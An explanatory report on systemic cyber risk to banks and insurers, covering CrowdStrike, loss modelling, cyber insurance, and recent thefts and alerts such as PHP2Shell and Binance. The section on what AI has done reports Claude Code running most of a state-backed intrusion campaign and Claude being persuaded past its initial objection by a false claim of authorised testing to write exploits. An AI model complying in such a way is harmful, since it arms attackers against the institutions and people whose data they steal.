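Open-source components are especially easy to miss because a user can download them without signing a contract. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Before they could begin to patch it, banks and other companies around the world had to find out whether they were using it, often inside products bought from other firms.

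The ECB wants authorities and firms to map these supply chains and look for single points of failure. A complete map would also be useful to an attacker, so whoever holds it would have to protect it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that customers run on their computers to detect intruders. The update's new detection settings used 21 pieces of input, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read the missing one from memory it was not supposed to use. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

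CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effect was large because CrowdStrike's customers include many big companies and public services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

Staff at several banks and brokers could not log in to their computers. The London Stock Exchange's website stopped publishing company news, although trading continued. The outage did not cause a financial crisis. Many banks keep their main account records on mainframes or Linux servers, which the update did not affect. Banks that used other security products could carry on as usual.

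Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. For many of them, a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first needed its recovery key, which was hard to get when the keys were stored on another crashed machine. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the outage.

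The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion, and notes that people regard it as the largest operational incident in history. The worldwide total must be higher, since most affected organisations were not among those 500. But by the test for destabilisation used earlier, the size of the losses matters less than whether people could still pay and borrow, and mostly they could.

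The CrowdStrike outage shows that one company's mistake can stop many firms within minutes. It is less useful for predicting the effect of an attack, because the cause was soon known, the bank records were intact, and CrowdStrike was trying to help. An attacker could strike on a busier day, hide the cause and attack again after the first repair.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. If an update goes to 1% of customers first and crashes their machines, the company can stop it before it reaches the other 99%. This makes it much less likely that many firms will fail at once, even if they all keep the same supplier. The drawback is that the remaining customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

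### A simulated attack on an AI supplier

In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulates an attack on a company that sells AI services to banks, such as fraud screening or credit scoring. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation has 60 invented suppliers and 220 invented banks, including 13 very large ones. The average bank uses about 11 suppliers, and the biggest supplier serves 194 banks.

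Attackers start by compromising one supplier. The damage then spreads over 25 to 30 days according to three rules:

1. A compromised supplier can infect any other supplier that shares a customer with it, with a 10% chance each day. Each infected supplier has an 18% chance of recovering each day.
2. An infected supplier can impair the banks it serves. Each hit adds between 10 and 35 points to the bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hits are more likely at banks that rely heavily on AI.
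3. A bank with an impairment of 40 or more causes losses at other banks that are financially exposed to it. If a bank has an exposure of $1 billion to one with an impairment of 50, it loses 55% of half that amount, or $275 million. A bank defaults when such losses exceed 94% of its capital.

| Where the attack starts | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier of low importance | 12 | $0 |
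| Ten suppliers of low importance | about 27 | almost $0 |
| One supplier of medium importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One of the most important suppliers | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| Two of the five most important suppliers | 187 | $3.0 trillion |

In Leytes's simulation, an attack on one of the most important suppliers causes about eight banks to default on average. If suppliers take twice as long to recover, the average loss rises from $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion. The main version leaves out withdrawals by depositors. When Leytes adds them, giving each customer of an impaired bank a 0.5% chance of leaving each day, the threshold for the worst 5% of simulated losses rises by about 18%.

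These losses depend heavily on the model's rules for how infections spread. The average supplier shares a customer with 41 others, so a newly infected supplier would infect about 23 of them before recovering if none were already infected. As a result, an attack on one important supplier spreads to 43 of the 60. In reality, an intruder cannot move from one supplier to another just because both serve the same bank. Leytes acknowledges that the spread would depend on shared code and login systems.

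The third rule is even harder to accept because it treats a bank with faulty computers as if it had failed to repay part of its debts. In the real attack on a supplier to American banks, late payments left other banks temporarily short of cash, which is different from the 55% loss the rule assumes. The published rules also let a bank's impairment rise but never fall, so the simulated banks cannot recover by switching to a backup or doing the work by hand, as the American banks did.

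The simulation also cannot estimate how often such an attack would happen, because it begins after the attackers have succeeded. Leytes generated the banks, suppliers and past incidents from statistical formulas and did not fit them to any country. Leytes warns readers not to treat any of the paper's numbers as a forecast for a real institution.

A more believable result is that a supplier's reach matters more than the number of suppliers attacked. But the comparison between ten small suppliers and one large one is not quite fair, because the ten together probably serve far fewer banks. A better test of whether concentration is dangerous would divide the large supplier's 194 customers among ten smaller companies and then attack some of those companies.

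### Are large suppliers safer than small ones?

Replacing one large supplier with many small ones could make banks less safe, because the large one may have much better defences. The ECB notes that big providers may get early access to the strongest AI models, as Microsoft and Google did with Mythos Preview, and have the experts to use them. Adrian and colleagues say that small suppliers of specialised financial software can be slower to patch, a particular problem in poorer countries, which rely more on such suppliers.

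Suppose that, in the example of the 100 banks, the large supplier has a 0.2% chance of failing each year, compared with 1% for each bank's own system. The average number of bank failures then drops from one a year to one every five years, but about once in 500 years all 100 banks fail together.

If 100 failures at once are only 100 times as harmful as one, the large supplier is clearly better. But the harm may grow faster than the number of failures, because fewer working banks are left to help the others. Suppose it grows with the square of the number, so that two failures in the same year are four times as harmful as one, and 100 are 10,000 times as harmful. The average harm each year is then about 2 with separate systems and 20 with the large supplier. To do as well as the separate systems, the large supplier would need a 0.02% chance of failure, which would make it about 50 times as safe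 as each of them.

Nobody has measured how quickly the harm grows, but it surely varies with the service. If a shared supplier of marketing software fails, each bank has a minor, separate problem, whereas customers cannot get around a failure in shared payment software by using another bank. The case for large suppliers is therefore strong for most of what banks buy, but weaker for payments and account records.

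Large suppliers also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee show that risk can rise with the number of users if each additional user increases the attacker's reward but not the cost of the attack. Adrian and colleagues consider AI less effective against custom-built systems, so small suppliers with unusual software have some protection. This advantage may shrink as models improve, and it does not help a small company that builds its product mostly from common components.

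Using more suppliers also achieves little if they all depend on the same cloud. Form3, one of the payment companies on the UK list, runs its services on several clouds at once. This protects its customers if one cloud provider fails, but not if Form3's own software has a flaw, because the same software presumably runs on every cloud. To guard against that too, a bank would need a second payment supplier with different software, ready to take over at short notice. Keeping one ready was too expensive for the clients of the American supplier that was attacked.

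## How large could the losses be, and could insurers carry them?

Most cyberattacks cost a firm less than $3 million, but a rare attack on many firms at once could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Estimates for the worst cases differ by a factor of a hundred because few large attacks have happened. Insurers can easily pay for ordinary attacks. They would probably survive a very large one too, partly because their policies would cover little of the loss, leaving victims to bear most of it.

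### Why the average says little about the worst year

Cyber losses have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Among a thousand cyberattacks, the largest may account for most of the combined losses.

Researchers often describe such losses with a power law. Above some minimum size:

**chance that a loss exceeds x = (minimum ÷ x)^a**

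The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 0.74, a loss ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare. Suppose events costing $1 billion happen once every five years, and losses come in only four sizes.

| Loss | How often | Addition to the average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Once in 5 years | $0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | Once in 28 years | $0.4 billion |
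| $100 billion | Once in 151 years | $0.7 billion |
| $1 trillion | Once in 832 years | $1.2 billion |

The rarest losses add the most to the average. An insurer with 20 years of records has about a 40% chance of having seen nothing worse than the $1 billion events. In that case, it would estimate the average at about $0.2 billion a year, when the true figure is $2.4 billion. If the index is 1 or lower, adding ever larger losses to the table raises the average without limit, so the distribution has an infinite mean. Real losses cannot exceed the world's wealth, so the true average is finite, but it depends on the largest possible loss, which nobody knows.

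### Estimates of the tail

Two studies cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 for most business sectors in losses from 2008 to 2020, and warned that such losses might be uninsurable.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar index. They used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. The number of victims per event, which they used as a proxy for cost, had a tail index of 0.74. They extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest event in their claims, would cost up to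 $200 billion and happen about once in 206 years. They consider a loss of that size insurable because five natural disasters in the past 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion.

The 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A distribution with a thinner tail fits the claims about as well and would make giant events much rarer. But past events suggest they could be more common. The researchers count nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion, whereas their model predicts about one in 28 years. They reply that 82% of past losses date from 1998 to 2004 and that victim counts are an inexact guide to cost. The $200 billion estimate is also doubtful, because it assumes that the largest recent events cost at most $2 billion. Other estimates for the CrowdStrike outage exceed $5 billion, and the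 same extrapolation from $5 billion gives $500 billion.

These claims all predate the AI models of 2026. If AI lets attackers reach more firms through one flaw, large events will become more frequent, but nobody has the data yet to estimate by how much. Past losses may also be a poor guide because most attackers wanted money and had little reason to wreck the economy, though a hostile state might.

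In an April 2024 study, the IMF found that the median reported loss was $0.4 million and that three quarters of losses were below $2.8 million. It also estimated the largest loss that any one firm in a country would suffer in a year.

| | Typical year | Once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | $141 million | $2.5 billion |
| Financial firms | $152 million | $2.2 billion |

The once-in-ten-years figure for financial firms was only $285 million in 2017. The IMF used losses from 2012 to 2021, a period short enough for a few huge losses to change the result. It included only countries with more than ten incidents a year and counted only direct costs, such as repairs, fines and lost income. When listed firms reported an incident, their market value usually fell by more than the direct cost. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was nearly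 three times the IMF's once-in-ten-years figure. A $2.2 billion loss could ruin a small bank, but JPMorgan spends $15 billion a year on technology alone.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The attackers planted it in accounting software that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks worldwide. Microsoft had published a patch for one of the flaws it exploited, but NotPetya also stole passwords from unpatched machines and used them to enter patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

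In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced 233 customers of eight listed companies that together lost $1.8 billion. They compared these customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from the eight. Relative to those firms, the customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%. The researchers conservatively put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct damage.

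The damage reached the stricken company's direct customers but had no measurable effect on those customers' own customers. Direct customers with at least five suppliers in the stricken company's industry also had no measurable losses. The others used up cash and drew on their bank credit lines at higher interest rates, which let them maintain investment and employment.

Working banks therefore helped to contain the losses. An attack that disabled several large banks would remove this protection just as companies needed to borrow. Crosignani and colleagues left financial firms out of their sample, so we cannot use their fourfold multiplier to estimate how far losses would spread from a bank.

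### The Lloyd's scenario

The insurance market Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payment system that disrupts business around the world. Estimated losses over five years ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three levels of severity. The $3.5 trillion figure that Lloyd's publicised is a weighted average of the three estimates.

This is lost output, or how much less the world economy would produce because of the attack. Suppose a country would normally produce 100 each year, but after an attack produces 97 in the first year, 99 in the second and 100 from then on. The five-year loss is 4, even though the economy has recovered by the third year, as Lloyd's assumes the world economy would. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so $3.5 trillion is roughly 3% of one year's production. Insurers would pay only a small part of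 this loss, because policies cover only certain costs for the customers who hold them.

The scenario assumes that the attack succeeds and then works out the consequences, so it is not a forecast. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's acknowledges that such an attack would need to be extremely sophisticated, since most payment companies run their own software and may have little in common. It also says the probability is hard to model with so few precedents.

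Lloyd's nevertheless gives the mildest version a 3.32% probability, which it describes both as the chance over five years and as a one-in-30-year event. These descriptions conflict, because a one-in-30-year event has about a 16% chance of happening within five years. Lloyd's multiplies loss by probability to get an expected loss of $140 billion, which would be several times higher if 3.32% were the yearly chance.

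Other methods give far lower figures. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from claims and expect a $2 trillion event about once in 900 years, whereas Lloyd's expects one once in 30 years. They also cite an academic study of six extreme scenarios in which losses ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The three methods define losses differently, but that probably explains only part of the gap. The rest comes from assumptions about how much stops working and for how long.

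### An insurer with a thousand customers

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies at $10,000 each, collecting $10 million a year. Each customer has a 1% chance each year of losing $500,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $5 million. Claims exceed premiums only if more than 20 customers have losses in the same year, which happens about once in 670 years.

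Now suppose that a flaw in shared software hits 200 customers at once. The claims come to $100 million, or ten years of premiums. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds only $1 million to the average yearly cost. But to pay all its claims in such a year, the insurer needs about $95 million on top of its premiums. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds another $7.6 million to the yearly cost, and the insurer must charge about $13,600 per policy before expenses.

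If AI lets attackers reach 400 customers through the same flaw, the average yearly cost rises by another $1 million, but the price has to rise to about $22,600. Cyber insurance could therefore become much more expensive or hard to buy, even if the average customer's losses barely change.

Insurers can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. This works well for hurricanes, because a storm in Florida does not damage houses in California. But if a reinsurer takes half the risk from ten such insurers, all their customers may use the same software. In the 200-customer case, the reinsurer would owe $500 million for a single flaw.

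### What insurance leaves out

GlobalData forecasts that cyber insurers will collect about $16.6 billion in premiums worldwide in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A $200 billion event would equal about twelve years of these premiums. Cyber premiums make up less than 1% of all property and casualty premiums, according to Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (2026), so the insurance industry as a whole could pay much more than it collects in cyber premiums.

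The uninsured share of losses is hard to measure because a firm without insurance files no claims. After the CrowdStrike outage, the analytics company Parametrix estimated that cyber policies would cover only 10% to 20% of the largest American companies' losses. Many of these companies had low limits on their cover or had agreed to bear the first part of any loss.

Policies also exclude some of the attacks that would matter most to the financial system. After NotPetya, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck under its property policies, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. In March 2023, Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to exclude from standalone cyber policies any state-backed attack that seriously impairs a country's ability to function. The ESRB's most severe scenario, in which a hostile state disables payment systems,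 would probably fall under such an exclusion, though insurers and customers might argue for years about who was responsible. Some policies also set lower limits for events in which one cause hits many customers, or exclude failures of power and telecoms networks.

### What insurers changed in 2026

Cyber insurance prices fell for most of the year, despite the alarm over AI. US prices levelled off only after 13 quarters of decline (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, an S&P Global Ratings report using data to July 2026, attributes the long fall to competition and abundant capital. Most insurers stayed profitable because they chose customers carefully and required them to have good security. S&P thinks prices may rise in the second half of 2027.

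Some insurers began to cover business that a policyholder loses when one of its suppliers suffers a cyber incident. S&P warns that this ties more claims to the same suppliers. Other insurers tightened terms or withdrew from unprofitable parts of the market.

New exclusions for AI have caused some confusion. The American law firm Fenwick describes general liability policies that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. These exclusions apply to harm from AI products, not to break-ins by hackers who use AI. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, says standard cyber policies still cover such break-ins. It found that Mythos had caused no immediate change in prices or policy structure.

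Reinsurers changed the form of their cover more than its price. They still mostly take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims, but increasingly sell cover that pays only when total claims, or claims from one event, exceed a threshold. In the example above, a reinsurer might pay everything over $20 million. Outside investors carry very little of the risk. By mid-July 2026 they had bought one new cyber catastrophe bond that year, a $35 million issue that loses them money if a major cloud service fails.

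Much of the rest consisted of warnings. In May a senior executive at the insurer Cowbell said that Mythos could find flaws on a scale nobody could defend against, according to Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* The insurance broker Marsh has since offered some evidence. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and Marsh attributes a significant number of them to AI. But four weeks of data is a small sample, and not every incident leads to a claim.

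S&P Global Ratings thinks gradual price rises are the most likely outcome. In its worse scenario, insurers keep prices too low, lose money for several years, and then raise prices sharply and sell less cover. Companies might then find insurance hardest to buy just after a wave of attacks.

### A public backstop

Governments could agree to pay part of the losses too large for insurers. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that officials assess whether such a backstop was needed. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy promised to explore one. A possible model is the US terrorism insurance programme, created after the 2001 attacks. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and the programme covers at most $100 billion of total losses a year.

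If a similar scheme with a $20 million deductible covered the insurer with a thousand customers, the government would pay $64 million of the $100 million in claims and the insurer would pay $36 million. The insurer would need about $31 million of spare capital instead of $95 million, so it could charge less or insure more firms.

The main objection is that taxpayers would bear losses companies could have prevented. Cheaper insurance might also make companies less careful about security, and insurers less careful about whom they insure. A government could limit both problems by requiring basic security from anyone who wants cover and recovering some of its costs through a later charge on all policies.

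A backstop would do little in the first days of a financial crisis. Insurers can take months to settle a large claim, while a bank that is missing incoming payments may need cash the same day.

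## What have attacks on financial firms shown so far?

Attackers have stolen billions of dollars from financial firms and interrupted services at many of them, but none of the attacks described here harmed the wider economy. The largest thefts began with employees' computers and passwords, a method that already worked before the AI models of 2026. The closest thing to a simultaneous failure came in October 2026, when banks took their own services offline as a precaution.

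### The alert of 22 October 2026

On 22 October 2026, central banks were monitoring a worldwide security threat (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). It was almost certainly PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used on the servers behind a large share of websites. Morina reported official advice to update immediately or take systems offline. The US National Security Agency and the FBI had given the same advice about PHP a day earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*).

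An attacker using PHP2Shell makes a server run out of memory in a way that corrupts the memory's contents. Whether the attacker can then run commands on the server depends on the PHP version and settings, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Neun Tage Blindflug* (2026), an article by executives of two companies that advise on and rate cybersecurity.

Researchers found the PHP flaws with AI's help. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Technical details leaked, so PHP's developers brought the patch forward to 21 October. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. That attacker may have used the leak or found the flaws independently.

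Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before they were announced, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the announcement, and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack by then, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move faster. A researcher at the security start-up Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, but a skilled team's success did not mean that criminals could immediately break into servers everywhere.

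On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. Ahmed (2026), in *CISA Confirms PHP2Shell Exploitation, Orders Federal Agencies to Patch*, treated this as confirmation of real attacks. But CISA counts failed attempts to run malicious code as exploitation, so the listing alone does not show that anyone got in.

The delay matters to banks that use such lists to decide what to patch first. A bank that waited for CISA would have started patching five days after the patch appeared and nine days after the first recorded attempt. Another common guide, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. Its estimate for PHP2Shell was roughly 5% to 12% in the first days and rose to 99.98% only around 26 October. The flaws' severity score of 9.2 out of 10 gave a better early warning, though many high-scoring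 flaws are never attacked.

Banks also had to find out where they were running PHP. On 29 October, one of the companies behind the German article scanned the internet-facing servers of the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market. It identified more than 12,000 servers, an average of about 120 per institution, with a range from 10 to over 2,500. The company could not always tell from the scan whether a server was patched, because some versions of Linux add security fixes without changing the version number that outsiders see.

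### How banks stopped their own services

In Japan, 85 of 95 regional banks suspended some services, according to Takaoka's *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣* (2026). MUFG Bank stopped taking online applications for investment accounts, and Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities carried out emergency maintenance, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026). Bangladesh's central bank shut its website, according to bdnews24's *Bangladesh Bank shuts website as global cyber threats raise alarm* (2026).

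Payments between banks continued. Qian (2026) reports in *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* that Japan's bankers' association had found no effect on interbank settlement by 22 October. Takaoka wrote four days later that the industry had avoided a paralysis of settlement. Customers who could not open an investment account could generally wait.

The suspensions were probably sensible, but they show that a shared flaw can disrupt many banks even if nobody breaks in. If the flaw had been in the software that sends payments between banks, the same advice would have left the authorities with a much harder choice between stopping payments by switching the system off and risking theft or corrupted records by leaving it on.

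Few countries have a good substitute if payments stop. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) describes a survey of 25 central banks, 23 of which (92%) said that ways to pay offline were unavailable or limited. Central banks therefore regard even one day without payments as a serious threat, although the survey does not measure how much economic damage that would cause.

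### The Binance theft

A week after the PHP alert, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) dates the theft to 29 October. The campaign had begun in June, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports Binance's account of how attackers reached the computers of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. Binance says they used a fake recruitment process, a tampered download for software developers and the company's internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor.

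The dispute over AI's role is partly about what "AI was involved" means. It could mean any of the following:

- The attackers used AI to plan or carry out the theft.
- Binance's engineers used AI to write software and became careless about what they installed.
- The attackers took over an AI tool that already had access to Binance's systems.

Binance's account supports the last of these. Landymore (2026) emphasised the engineers' role in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"*. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and letting it write the code. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only Binance's own AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

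Segal's view fits the evidence better than the claim that AI carried out the theft. North Korean hackers have used fake job offers for years, and tampered developer software is also an old method. The internal tool could still have mattered a great deal if it had more access than the engineers did. Suppose an engineer's account can read 50 systems and an AI assistant can read 500 to answer everyone's questions. An intruder who controls the assistant can search ten times as many systems, and may attract less notice because the assistant normally reads many files. If the tool had no extra access, it may only have saved the attackers time.

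Binance, which lost $6.3 billion, also has an incentive to describe an elaborate attack rather than a simple mistake. However, its repairs are consistent with its account. It rebuilt systems and cancelled login credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

Ordinary controls, which work whether or not the attacker uses AI, might have stopped the theft at several points. Binance could have allowed its engineers to install only approved software, separated their computers from the wallet systems, and given its AI tools access only to what each task required. It could also have required a second person to check large transfers on a separate device.

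Binance told customers it would cover their losses. It said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, and it reported that $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. If it recovered only that amount, it would still have lost about $3.5 billion. A loss of that size could ruin a smaller exchange and leave its customers unpaid.

### Bybit, the closest comparison

Before Binance, the largest theft of this kind was from another cryptocurrency exchange, Bybit, which lost about $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and then altered the approval page. Bybit's staff thought they were approving a routine transfer, but what they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

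Both thefts started with software developers and ended with the systems that control large wallets. The Bybit developer worked for a supplier, while at Binance the attackers reached the exchange's own engineers. The Bybit theft can be explained without assuming that the attackers used an advanced AI model. The Binance theft was 4.5 times as large, but the size of a theft depends heavily on how much money the wallet holds, so the difference is weak evidence that AI made the attackers more capable.

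The attack on Bybit also caused a run. Customers made more than 350,000 withdrawal requests within hours and took out over $4 billion. Bybit borrowed cryptocurrency from other firms, kept paying and replaced the missing reserves within three days. The run was on a single firm, which survived because others would lend to it.

Bank depositors might react differently. Cryptocurrency customers have more reason to leave quickly, because they have no deposit insurance and have seen other exchanges collapse, and they can move money at any hour. But Bybit could tell customers within hours how much it had lost, whereas a bank with corrupted records might not know.

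### A stolen login at a Brazilian payment connector

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix, which moves money instantly at any hour. On 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's connection to take at least 800 million reais (about $150 million) from accounts that several institutions kept at the central bank. Police said a C&M employee had sold his login and then helped the thieves, for a total of about 15,000 reais (less than $3,000).

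AI had no known part in the theft. The thieves didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the payment system treated their instructions as genuine. Faster patching would not have helped. C&M could have required two people to approve unusual payments, and the institutions could have limited how much could leave their accounts overnight.

The theft reached several institutions through one supplier, C&M, but the money came from the institutions' own reserves, not customers' balances. The central bank then cut C&M off, so some institutions temporarily lost access to Pix. As in the PHP alert, the defensive response caused part of the interruption. Accepting that interruption to stop the theft was reasonable, but cutting off a supplier that served most of the country's banks would be much harder.

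Two months later, attackers sent about 710 million reais in unauthorised transfers through another connector, Sinqia. In September the central bank limited single transfers to 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through such suppliers. Under that limit, thieves would need more than 53,000 transfers to take 800 million reais, which would give a bank's monitoring system far more chances to detect the theft.

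### NetScaler

Many banks use Citrix's NetScaler to control access from the internet to their internal systems. Vulnerabilities in it are valuable to attackers because exploiting one may give them the same access as a logged-in user. In September 2026 attackers exploited a NetScaler zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, against financial and government organisations. This does not by itself show that AI helped, since attackers were already exploiting unknown NetScaler flaws in 2023.

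An attack in November 2023 shows how an unpatched software flaw can disrupt a market. Criminals used ransomware against the American brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The brokerage had apparently not patched a NetScaler flaw, known as Citrix Bleed, that Citrix had published a fix for four weeks earlier. The brokerage could not settle some trades in US government bonds electronically, so staff sent settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. It briefly owed $9 billion, many times its capital, to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades.

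The parent bank put in money, customers sent trades through other firms, and the market kept working. But a cyberattack through a flaw in one product had taken down a customer's computers and left a large American bank waiting for $9 billion. Similar shortages of money followed the attack on the American banking supplier.

Installing the patch promptly would probably have protected ICBC, but patching cannot protect a bank against a zero-day or remove an intruder already inside. Attackers using Citrix Bleed could steal the tokens that kept users logged in and keep using them after the victim installed the fix, so firms also had to end every active session. A bank facing the 2026 attacks would have had to rely on limiting what NetScaler could reach and on looking for intruders afterwards.

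### What AI is known to have done

Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The AI searched networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

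Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic did not say whether any of the victims were financial firms. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. The campaign is good evidence that attackers have used AI to target financial institutions, but not that it got them into a bank. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

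In a case outside finance, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported in 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer records. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Claude objected at first but later helped find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Some of the agencies denied being breached. If Gambit is right, AI let one attacker do work that would normally need a team, although stealing records from an agency is easier than stopping a payment system.

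AI has also helped attackers who had little skill. Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker exploited no software flaws, relying instead on weak passwords and control pages that owners had left open to the internet, and moved on when systems were better protected. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have blocked much of this campaign. AI made it possible to try a large number of systems, which mainly endangers firms that lack basic protections.

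### National counts and warnings

Japan had the most striking rise in reported attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. The Straits Times' *Japan companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI had counted 723 cybersecurity incidents in Japan by 20 October.

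One of the victims was a foreign exchange trading service run by GMO Internet. The company rejected a ransom demand and offered customers 5,000 yen and six months of free service. Its chief executive said that the internet was "now starting to break down". We can't tell from a ransom demand whether the attackers used AI, and the chief executive's remark is better evidence of alarm than of financial instability.

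The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks. If criminals break into one supplier that holds data for 100 companies, the regulator may receive 100 reports. Publicity about a wave of attacks leads firms to check their systems and find older break-ins. But neither effect can easily explain an eightfold rise on its own, so attacks in Japan probably did increase sharply.

CyberScoop wrote in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

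That is only partly reassuring, because many organisations do not follow good practice, as Verizon's patching records showed. If each attempt takes less effort and attackers can keep trying indefinitely, a weakness that went unnoticed for years may soon be found.

According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Critical infrastructure includes energy, water and hospitals as well as finance, so the warning gives banks a reason to prepare but does not show that attackers have broken into them.

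### Why the record is incomplete

Attackers do not report their tools, and a victim may find the same traces whether a person or a model ran the commands. Investigators can look for unusual speed, model-written comments in the code, or records of an attacker's conversations with a model. Skilled attackers can hide most of these signs.

AI companies see more, but only what their own customers do. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for example, covers people it caught using its own models. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer would not appear in such a study. The published cases therefore probably overstate the role of American commercial models and miss attackers who moved to open ones.

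Official totals have different gaps. The ECB's November 2026 analysis of AI and cyberattacks used the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which collects publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) notes that the database leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals who only want money. Ransomware attacks on banks could therefore increase while the database's total stayed the same.

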